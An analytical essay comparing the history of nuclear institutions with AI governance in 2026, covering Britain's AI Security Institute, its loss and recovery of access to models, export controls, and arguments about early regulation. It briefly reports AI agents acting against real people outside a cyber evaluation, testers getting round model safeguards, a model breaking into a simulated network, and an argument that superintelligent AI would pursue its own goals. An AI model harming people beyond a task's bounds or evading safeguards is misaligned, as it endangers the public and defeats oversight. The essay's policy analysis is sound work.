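The Soviet Union created a Special Committee to build a bomb on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, and put Stalin's security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge. France founded its atomic energy commissariat, the CEA, in October. The United States already had the Manhattan Project, but Congress did not create a civilian successor until August 1946. Times in the table are in completed months from Hiroshima. The last column shows when each country first had a reactor safety regulator outside the organisation that built or promoted reactors.

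| Country | First post-war atomic body or law | Months | Main purpose | Separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Special Committee, August 1945 | 0 | Build a bomb | 1983 |
| France | CEA, October 1945 | 2 | Develop atomic energy for science, industry and defence | 1973 |
| United States | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 11 | Run the national programme | 1975 |
| Canada | Atomic Energy Control Act, August 1946 | 12 | Control uranium and atomic secrets | The board created by the act |
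| Britain | Atomic Energy Act, November 1946 | 15 | Promote and control atomic energy | 1960 |
| India | Atomic Energy Commission, August 1948 | 36 | Develop atomic energy | 1983, reporting to the commission |

Nuclear bodies also appeared in many places at once, but most governments founded them to develop atomic energy rather than regulate it. Canada came closest to founding a regulator. Its control board could license atomic work, while the National Research Council ran the country's reactor at Chalk River, but the board spent its first years mainly guarding uranium and secrets. Britain set up a separate inspectorate only after a reactor that made plutonium for bombs caught fire at Windscale in 1957.

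A count of national atomic bodies in 1948 partly measures an arms race, because another atomic commission in the 1940s might have meant another nuclear power. An American law of 1946 ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, and in January 1947 British ministers secretly decided to make their own bomb. AI safety institutes only study models that private companies build, so a new institute adds another tester.

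The first post-war body devoted to nuclear control was international, which the usual account also gets wrong. The UN created its Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) more than six months before the US Congress passed its atomic energy law. With AI, national institutes came first, and the UN's scientific panel followed the British institute by 21 months.

### Rules that travelled with the fuel

American influence over nuclear rules came later, through trade. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed the US government to share civilian nuclear technology with any country that signed a cooperation agreement. Turkey signed the first in June 1955, and several dozen governments had followed by the end of the decade.

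An early agreement typically covered one small research reactor. The United States leased the buyer up to six kilograms of uranium-235, in fuel enriched to no more than 20 per cent, too low for a practical bomb. The buyer promised not to use the material for weapons or pass it on without permission. It also agreed to keep records and let American inspectors check them. Agreements on power reactors also let the United States review a plant's design and approve where the owner sent its spent fuel. When the IAEA was ready, it took over many of these checks.

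Governments accepted these conditions because the United States was almost the only seller of enriched uranium outside the communist countries until the 1970s. A buyer that broke its promise could lose its fuel supply. Reactor safety rules also spread with the exports. Spain, for example, expected an imported plant to meet the licensing rules of the country that designed it.

The system had gaps. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a reactor supplied by Canada, using heavy water from the United States. The supply agreements required peaceful use but didn't provide for inspections. Congress responded in 1978 by requiring most buyers of American nuclear exports to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused, and the requirement became much weaker when France replaced the United States as the fuel supplier for India's power station at Tarapur.

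Computing power may be the equivalent for AI. American companies own most of it, and Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) puts the five largest cloud companies' share at about 70 per cent of the world total. The Biden administration came close to copying the nuclear arrangement in January 2025. It published a rule that would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries and let foreign data centres buy more if they met American security standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply.

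Even that rule dealt with smuggled chips and stolen model weights, and would not have required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. The United States has since used its position mainly to withhold AI from foreigners, as with its export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026. It could require other countries to adopt safety rules in exchange for access to its models or chips, but it would first need to adopt such rules itself.

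The nuclear agreements are also an awkward precedent for Britain or the EU. Under those agreements, the American seller inspected the buyer, because the danger was what the buyer might do with the fuel. With frontier AI, foreign buyers want to inspect the seller. They own neither the chips nor the models, so their main leverage is refusing to buy.

### Gains and costs of building in parallel

Building institutions in several countries at once lets governments try different methods. China registers AI services, California requires companies to publish their own safety plans, the EU requires them to manage risks, and Britain tests models. If one method fails, governments can copy another. A single world regulator would have had to choose among these methods in 2023, when nobody knew which would work.

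Building institutions in several countries at once protects AI oversight against a change of government in one of them. President Trump cancelled Biden's reporting order, and the American institute now publishes less about American models. But the British institute continued to test American models and report the results, and the EU's law did not depend on the US government. Nuclear governance had less of this protection in 1946, when a Soviet refusal was enough to stop the UN Atomic Energy Commission.

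The EU's rules can influence foreign companies because few of them want to lose European customers. Most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice. But a company can avoid the rules by staying out of the market, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept new image-processing models out of Europe, citing unpredictable regulation. Market pressure is weakest over a model that its developer doesn't sell in Europe, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which went only to American organisations.

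Building institutions in several countries at once also spreads scarce experts thinly. The British institute has over a hundred technical specialists (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*), while the EU's AI Office has fewer than half as many people in its safety unit. Both examine models from the same few companies and have to recruit from the small number of people who know how to do this work.

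Companies also face overlapping duties. If a developer's agent breaks into a computer system in 2027, the developer might have to tell New York within 72 hours, California within 15 days and the European Commission "without undue delay". President Trump's AI task force added a federal demand on 9 October 2026 that developers report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), although Congress had passed no law requiring it. Large developers can handle the extra paperwork, but contradictory orders would be more serious. The American export controls of June barred foreigners from using Mythos 5. A month after those controls ended, the Commission gained the power to demand access to such models. If the two had overlapped, Anthropic might have had to break one government's rules to obey the other's.

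Britain's largest disadvantage is distance, because the developers its AI Security Institute most needs to test are mostly in California. In the same speech, Narayan, the AI minister, compared AI oversight to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. But those mills were in Britain, and the inspectors could enter them without the owner's consent, a power the institute lacks.

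### How Britain lost access and got it back

Britain's voluntary arrangement was working well in spring 2026, giving its institute early access that the EU could not yet compel. The institute tested an early version of Mythos in April, while European officials were still asking Anthropic for access. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations to have had Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release.

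Another speaker in that debate said the institute had found ways round the models' safeguards and Anthropic had released the models anyway, and asked the government to give the institute power to delay or stop a launch. The minister did not dispute the account but replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks in their own sectors.

Anthropic then left the institute out of its tests of Mythos 5.1, which launched on 1 September, but let similar American organisations take part, according to a Financial Times report cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared that more American companies would turn protectionist. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

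The apparent explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the American government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

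A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, so the evidence for it is fairly strong, but it shows only a request to wait, not a legal ban. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. It is less clear that the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that it did, but Anthropic had launched the model three weeks before the report, and nobody has published the date of the request. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said only that it was working with the American government to expand access to partners at home and abroad.

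The companies were free to refuse, but Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, relaying Politico, describes a choice between withholding models from the British and annoying the White House. Three months earlier the US government had forced Anthropic to switch off two models, so a polite request probably carried a lot of weight.

### What the institute could do meanwhile

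The institute had, however, already tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, argued in a letter to MPs that it could still test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". His argument has some merit because rival models tend to reach similar abilities within months of one another, but a test of Astra can't show whether the safeguards on Mythos 5.1 work.

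The institute could also test open-weight models without anyone's permission. According to AISI, the leading Chinese ones were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking skills, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. So British testers can study roughly what the best models could do half a year ago. At the time horizon's recent growth rate, that lag is about one to one and a half doublings.

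The AI Security Institute could not have run its riskiest tests on any model for part of September. During one of its cyber evaluations, AI agents had acted against real people outside the test. The institute reported this in August, paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and was ready to resume most testing only around the end of September, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The incident would have given American officials a reason for caution, but Politico's source gave a different one.

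### Access by permission

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, and Narayan announced the next day that testing had resumed. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, so the public account of the reversal comes almost entirely from the British side. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, but NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan credited a recent meeting between King Charles, ministers and technology executives.

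The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and Politico had not listed Google among the companies that received the request. Better evidence of renewed access came on 1 December, when the institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, OpenAI said the institute had tested a version of the newer model before its release in November. That confirms renewed access to OpenAI's models, but not to Anthropic's.

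Britain would have missed these results. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network called "Zero Energy" and expected it to challenge models for much longer. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it on the first attempt, in a little over five hours and with about $50 of computing. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) notes that the network had no human defenders and that the models lacked their usual safeguards. Even so, Britain's cybersecurity agency urged organisations to review their defences immediately.

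Britain's nuclear exclusion lasted almost twelve years, compared with about six weeks between the launch of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement. Congress restored full cooperation only in July 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb and so had something to trade. Britain received a treaty then, whereas a later White House request could undo the assurance it received in 2026. Outsiders might not notice such a reversal for some time because, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers refuse to give ongoing updates on which models the institute is testing.

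### Other middle powers, and China

Britain is trying to rely less on Washington by working with countries in a similar position. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, named France, Germany and Canada as partners, but insisted that this would not weaken ties with the United States. In October Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 agreement. According to the text published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, the two countries will develop compatible security standards, share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

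The prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further on 30 November and offered the institute's expertise to other governments. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his aims for the compact he has proposed to the G20. He wants humans to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to be open about risks and quick to report incidents, and independent experts to be able to check the developers' work. He also wants to keep AI from people who would misuse it.

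Cooperation of this kind can save money and produce common standards, but it can't give the partners access that none of them has. They would gain more influence by acting together as customers, for instance by refusing to buy models that no independent institute had tested. British ministers want to gain influence by making the country a supplier. They told the Lords they were investing £1.6 billion in British AI companies and hardware to create technology that others can't do without. The American fuel agreements followed the same logic, but Britain doesn't yet have a product that other countries depend on nearly as much as they depended on enriched uranium.

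China is outside the International Network, although its regulator has binding powers over public AI services. British and American testers can still study models from several leading Chinese developers without Chinese consent, because those developers publish their weights. But the testers can't see a model before its release or how the company handles it internally. Chinese officials could help with both, since the companies are under their authority.

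Nuclear institutions also went a long time without China, which joined the IAEA in 1984 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992. But China had a small arsenal then, whereas it is now one of the two leading powers in AI. Its absence is more like what a Soviet absence from the nuclear treaties of the 1960s would have been. China has also proposed its own body, a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, so there may eventually be two networks.

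### The effect on the leading developers

In the United States, foreign activity probably did speed up the first step. Kamala Harris announced the American institute in London on the first day of Britain's summit, and the timing seems unlikely to have been a coincidence. Biden's executive order might have led to the institute anyway, but perhaps later.

For binding rules, the gain from several jurisdictions acting at once was small. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, five months before California's law took effect, so American developers had lasting legal duties under EU law before they had any under state law. But California could enforce its law from the first day, seven months before the Commission could enforce the EU's. Neither law sped up Congress, which had still not passed a frontier AI law by December 2026. The Trump administration gave the American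 institute the task of resisting foreign regulation, so European rules may have hardened opinion in Washington against regulation.

China's first binding rules on generative AI took effect before the first AI safety institute or summit existed, so countries building institutions in parallel can't have sped them up.

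## Does faster institution-building make AI safer?

Some people take comfort from the nuclear record, because the world has lived with the bomb for eighty-one years and no government has used one in war since Nagasaki. The hopeful argument about AI builds on that record like this:

1. The main international nuclear institutions came years after the bomb.
2. The world has avoided nuclear war all the same.
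3. AI institutions are coming sooner, relative to the danger.
4. So governments will probably manage AI at least as well as they managed nuclear weapons.

This argument is a reconstruction. The people who come closest to making it in print accept parts of it but don't reach its conclusion. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), count infectious diseases as well as nuclear weapons among the global risks that people have governed, and write that we "must do the same for AI". The Elders (2026), a group of former leaders that Robinson once chaired, add the ban on chemical weapons and the repair of the ozone layer to these examples. In 2023 the group had proposed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the IAEA as models for AI.

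None of them thinks AI governance is on course. The Elders begin their 2026 statement by accusing governments of failing to protect people from AI. In November, Robinson told Irish radio that AI had "gone far enough" and called for a pause, according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*. She thought it would be useful if the "AI bubble" burst, because that would give people time to set up proper governance. Robinson uses the past to show that governments can control a dangerous technology. The conclusion that they probably will also requires the claim about speed, which she evidently doesn't believe.

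### What prevented nuclear war

The argument that building institutions faster makes AI safer assumes that nuclear institutions helped prevent a war. If something else prevented it, building similar institutions faster for AI would add little safety.

Deterrence is the usual rival explanation for why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Once both superpowers could retaliate, neither could start a nuclear war without expecting to be destroyed. But deterrence can't explain why the United States didn't use the bomb in the four years after World War II, when no other country had it, or why President Truman didn't use it in Korea, when the Soviet arsenal was still tiny. Leaders' own restraint must be part of the explanation.

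Luck accounts for some of it too. A commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* counted 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. In one case, in September 1983, Soviet computers reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. The NPT had been in force for thirteen years and the hotline for twenty, but neither influenced his decision.

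The peaceful outcome proves little, as a rough calculation shows. If each of the 21 close calls had independently carried a 5 per cent chance of war, the chance of getting through all of them would have been 0.95²¹, or about 34 per cent. At 1 per cent each, it would have been about 81 per cent. Survival is unsurprising in either case, so we can't infer from it whether the world was fairly safe or narrowly escaped war. There is also a selection effect, since nobody would be making the hopeful argument after a nuclear war.

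One large shock could have changed how the early nuclear period turned out, so Zaidi and Dafoe sensibly advise readers to look at how people made particular decisions rather than treat the outcome as the main evidence.

By that rule, the strongest case for crediting institutions is the small number of nuclear powers. President Kennedy feared there would be 15 to 25 by the 1970s, and there are nine today. Inspections and the NPT made a secret programme harder to run and easier to condemn. American pressure also contributed, for example by pushing Taiwan and South Korea to give up their weapons programmes. Institutions deserve much less credit for how the two superpowers treated each other, because the worst crises over Berlin and Cuba came before the hotline, the test ban and the NPT.

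It is also doubtful that whatever kept the nuclear peace would work on AI. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, from June 2026, argues that people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, whereas an AI system far more capable than humans would pursue its own objectives. If so, neither fear of retaliation nor a leader's conscience would restrain it, and the essay calls for an international ban on building one. This objection depends on a disputed forecast about what companies will be able to build. It doesn't apply to people who misuse today's models, some of whom governments can deter by threatening to punish them.

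### Early or in time

Even if institutions did help with nuclear weapons, an early start on AI is useful only if the institutions become effective before the danger becomes severe. Suppose a new institution needs five years to become effective. If the danger takes fifteen years to become severe, a government could wait four years before founding the institution and still have six years to spare. If the danger takes three years, an institution founded immediately would still become effective two years too late.

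Governments acted late to protect the ozone layer, but the delay did limited harm. In June 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Governments did not sign the Montreal Protocol, which limits these gases, until September 1987. The damage built up slowly, and the ozone layer recovers over decades once emissions fall. By contrast, the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission (UNAEC) opened five months after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union had its own bomb before the commission had achieved anything.

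Acting early also has risks. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, recalls a dilemma that the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Regulators who act early can easily change a technology's course but don't yet know which risks matter. If they wait, they know more, but change is harder. As an example of acting too early, Chesterman cites the United States, which fell behind in stem-cell research after restrictions in 2001. The example of waiting too long is social media, whose harms governments are struggling with after two decades of inaction. Similarly, an AI institute founded early could spend its first years testing for the wrong dangers.

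The weakest part of the hopeful argument is the claim that AI institutions are early relative to the danger. The claim is true of the first bodies, because Britain founded its institute before AI had done anything comparable to Hiroshima. But nobody knows when the severe danger will arrive, so nobody can say how much time the early start has gained. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the UN's scientific panel. In allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'* (July 2026), Bengio said that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, and Ressa said that the consequences of waiting were getting worse. Their statements are judgments rather than measurements, but they fit the count in doublings, where most of AI's lead over the IAEA disappears.

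### The pessimistic argument

One can start from the same record and reach the opposite conclusion:

1. The US government had control of atomic energy within seventeen months of Hiroshima.
2. Four years after ChatGPT, companies remain largely free to build and release frontier AI.
3. Governments had decades to learn from nuclear crises, and AI may give them less time.
4. So governments will probably manage AI worse than they managed nuclear weapons.

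This argument is also a reconstruction, but its parts are easier to find in print. The Elders complain that a small number of mostly private companies are shaping AI with too little oversight. Chesterman, more carefully, writes that states can still regulate markets and restrict chips, but private firms decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it. The essay in Persuasion treats the American government's voluntary reviews and export controls as real steps that "fall far short".

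The argument is flawed because government control is not the same as safety. Stalin's government moved fastest, and it set up its atomic committee to build a bomb. The US Atomic Energy Commission used its powers to make thousands of weapons. Fast public control did nothing to stop the arms race and probably helped both sides pursue it. A government that took over its AI companies might also do so to win a race.

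Governments could pause nuclear testing without a treaty or new law because they owned the bombs and test sites. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union did so in late 1958. AI regulators mostly lack this option, since a similar pause in AI training would require either the companies' agreement or a law that neither the United States nor the EU has. The pessimists are therefore right that public control makes it easier to stop, but the 1958 pause also ended as soon as one government wanted it to, when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

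The point about learning time is stronger. Nuclear institutions improved mainly after something went wrong. The US-Soviet hotline and the test ban came within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. After inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991, the IAEA's board took about six years to approve wider inspections. If the AI time horizon kept doubling at its pace since GPT-4, it would double sixteen times in six years. A correction that slow would address systems that companies had long since replaced.

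Zaidi and Dafoe also give a reason to expect less breathing space with AI. Nuclear arsenals eventually stopped being worth enlarging, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. They also draw a more encouraging contrast. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems in the 1940s and knew less about each other than today's great powers do. The rivalry over AI has grown since they wrote that in 2021, but American and Chinese officials at least have a dialogue on AI to build on.

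Governments have also reacted quickly to AI's first serious incidents. The US–China incident channel and the White House Accord both came within three months of the attack on Hugging Face. That speed is evidence against the pessimists' view, but both arrangements are weak, which supports it.

### Was nuclear governance slow?

The nuclear record is the standard in both arguments. If nuclear governance was unusually slow, AI governance could develop faster and still be slow. A former OECD official who represented the organisation at the G20 made a related point in IPS Journal in October 2026: "Governments know how to move quickly when they want." The article's examples include the International Energy Agency, which helps oil-importing countries deal with shortages, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

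The table also includes ozone and civil aviation, whose world body is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It shows times in completed months and dates treaties by when they were signed.

| Problem | Start event | Body or treaty | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money laundering | UN drug convention, December 1988 | Financial Action Task Force, July 1989 | 6 |
| Oil supply | Arab oil cuts, October 1973 | International Energy Agency, November 1974 | 12 |
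| Ozone, from the discovery of the hole | British paper on Antarctica, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 |
| Ozone, from the first warning | Molina and Rowland's paper, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 158 |
| Aviation | First powered flight, December 1903 | Paris Convention, October 1919; ICAO, April 1947 | 189; 519 |
| Nuclear | Hiroshima, August 1945 | UNAEC; IAEA; NPT | 5; 143; 274 |
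| AI | ChatGPT, November 2022 | UK institute; EU enforcement | 11; 44 |

Hiroshima was a public shock, so the fair comparisons are with the oil cuts, which led to the International Energy Agency, and the discovery of the ozone hole, which led to the Montreal Protocol. The IAEA took five times as long as the Montreal Protocol and almost twelve times as long as the energy agency. The EU's 44 months were fast compared with the IAEA's 143 but slow compared with the other two, and the EU had no rival power to persuade. By this standard, nuclear governance was slow to produce anything more than a commission, so beating it is a small achievement for AI regulators.

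However, the table can't show that governments are usually quick, because it lists bodies that people remember for having worked. Robinson and Üzümcü cite infectious disease as a success, but governments have also been slow in that field. The World Health Organization declared covid a global emergency in January 2020, and its members adopted a pandemic agreement 63 months later. Chesterman cites climate change as a warning, since scientists largely agree about the problem and governments still find it hard to act.

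### Why the quick ones were quick

Sixteen countries set up the International Energy Agency quickly because they already agreed on most things. Nearly all were rich oil importers, and they created the agency inside the OECD, which they already belonged to. They promised to keep emergency stocks and share oil in a severe shortage. They did not need the consent of the Arab exporters who had caused the crisis, or of France, which stayed out until 1992.

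No single shock led to the task force on money laundering. The leaders of the G7 announced it at their Paris summit and invited a few other governments to join. It needed no treaty, and it published its first forty recommendations in April 1990. Governments carried them out through the banking regulators and prosecutors they already had. The recommendations weren't legally binding, but countries came under pressure to follow them later, when the task force began naming those that ignored them and banks became wary of doing business there.

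Ozone was harder, because the treaty had to change what companies made. But only a limited number of companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support international limits in 1986, when substitutes looked feasible. A domestic ban had already ended American producers' sales for most spray cans, and they did not want foreign rivals to escape regulation. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, so countries were better off joining. It also let members tighten the limits as the science improved, which they did within three years. Governments already had a framework convention to which they could attach the protocol, signed in Vienna in March 1985, two months before the paper on the ozone hole appeared.

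Frontier AI resembles the ozone case in one useful respect, which is that a few companies do most of the work. Two differences matter more, because no harmless substitute for frontier AI is in sight and the United States and China each see it as a source of power over the other. The founders of the energy agency could leave out the countries that had caused the problem, but an AI agency without the United States and China would leave out most of the developers.

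The IPS Journal article offers a partial way round national vetoes. When experts assess how a country applies the OECD's convention against bribery, the members approve the report by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can't block it alone. Bernard Baruch wanted something similar for atomic energy in 1946, but his rule would have permitted punishment by war, whereas an OECD report mainly embarrasses the country. The OECD's rule is therefore easier to accept but also weaker. Another obstacle, according to the article, is that few countries have anyone whose job is to supervise AI, whereas committees of banking supervisors work because their members have roughly the same job at home.

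Speed doesn't make an institution last, either. The article says the OECD's 2021 agreement on a minimum corporate tax unravelled when President Trump withdrew the United States. The OPCW, Üzümcü's old organisation, enforces a treaty signed almost 78 years after the first large gas attack at Ypres. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in October 2026 the OPCW's new head warned that it was running out of money because the United States and other members had not paid their dues on time. Earlier that year, OPCW inspectors confirmed that Syria's former government had hidden dozens of chemical munitions from them, although Syria joined the treaty in 2013.

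### Does change require a crisis?

Most of the quick cases followed a shock, which fits Chesterman's main claim in 2026 that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He traces the League of Nations and the United Nations to the two world wars, the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo on chemical weapons to the trenches of the First World War. He allows that swift action is sometimes possible, citing the Montreal Protocol. But he describes AI as a fast-moving challenge with no consensus about the problem and even less willingness to act together. He sees the renaming of the British and American institutes within two years of Bletchley as a sign of how quickly attention shifts.

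His list shows that large institutions have often followed disasters, but not how often disasters produce no institution or the wrong one. Hiroshima was an unmistakable crisis, yet the first international body it led to, UNAEC, failed. A crisis may therefore be close to necessary for a strong international body, but it is not enough.

The AI record so far is consistent with a modest version of the claim. Governments have acted without a disaster to prompt them, but they have not founded an international body with binding authority over frontier AI.

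If Chesterman is right, the practical question is whether governments can recover from the crisis that moves them to act. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". According to Rzeczpospolita's *Czy AI doprowadzi do nowej Hiroszimy* (2026), Yvette Cooper, the British foreign secretary, warned in the summer that a lack of global rules would lead to a catastrophe on the scale of Hiroshima.

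Chesterman describes how governments behave, so his claim doesn't conflict with Miotti's advice about how they should. Drafting a treaty on frontier AI is also an option between waiting and banning. Even if no government will sign it today, the draft could be useful if a shock makes governments want one, as happened with Vannevar Bush's early plan for atomic control and the Vienna convention on ozone.

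### The case for aviation

Some people prefer aviation to nuclear weapons as a model for AI governance. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) cites the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) as a shared framework that replaced differing national rules and contributed to a dramatic fall in accident rates. Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups. She wants governments to begin with common science and measurement, and compares present AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed speed limits or crash tests.

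Civil aviation resembles AI more closely than nuclear weapons do in several ways. Private companies build and fly most civil aircraft, the public uses them every day, and they constantly cross borders. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes technical standards, and national authorities apply and enforce them. Governments have a strong reason to comply, because an airline that other countries consider unsafe can lose the right to land there. ICAO's standards also separate accident investigation from blame, which encourages pilots and manufacturers to report what went wrong. AI developers might report more incidents under such a rule, though governments would have to ensure it did not excuse serious negligence.

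The aviation record is less helpful on speed. Finlay dates ICAO to 1944, when governments signed the founding convention in Chicago, but the convention took effect only in April 1947, more than forty years after the first powered flight. Better engines, radar and training also made flying safer, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to ICAO. Much of the rest of the improvement came from investigating crashes. An air crash kills at most a few hundred people and leaves wreckage to examine, and regulators can then ground every aircraft of the same type. That method suits AI break-ins and faulty products. It would not work for an irreversible disaster, and nobody can withdraw a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded.

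The Chicago negotiators also succeeded partly because they left out the hardest subjects. Britain wanted an international authority to allocate routes and regulate fares, but the United States refused, and governments settled those matters later in separate deals. The Soviet Union stayed away from the conference and did not join ICAO until 1970. Between the wars, campaigners who feared bombing had tried to put aviation itself under international control. Those efforts failed, though Zaidi and Dafoe regard them as perhaps the next best parallel after the nuclear one. The Chicago Convention, which governments signed eight months before the bombing of Hiroshima, does not apply to military aircraft.
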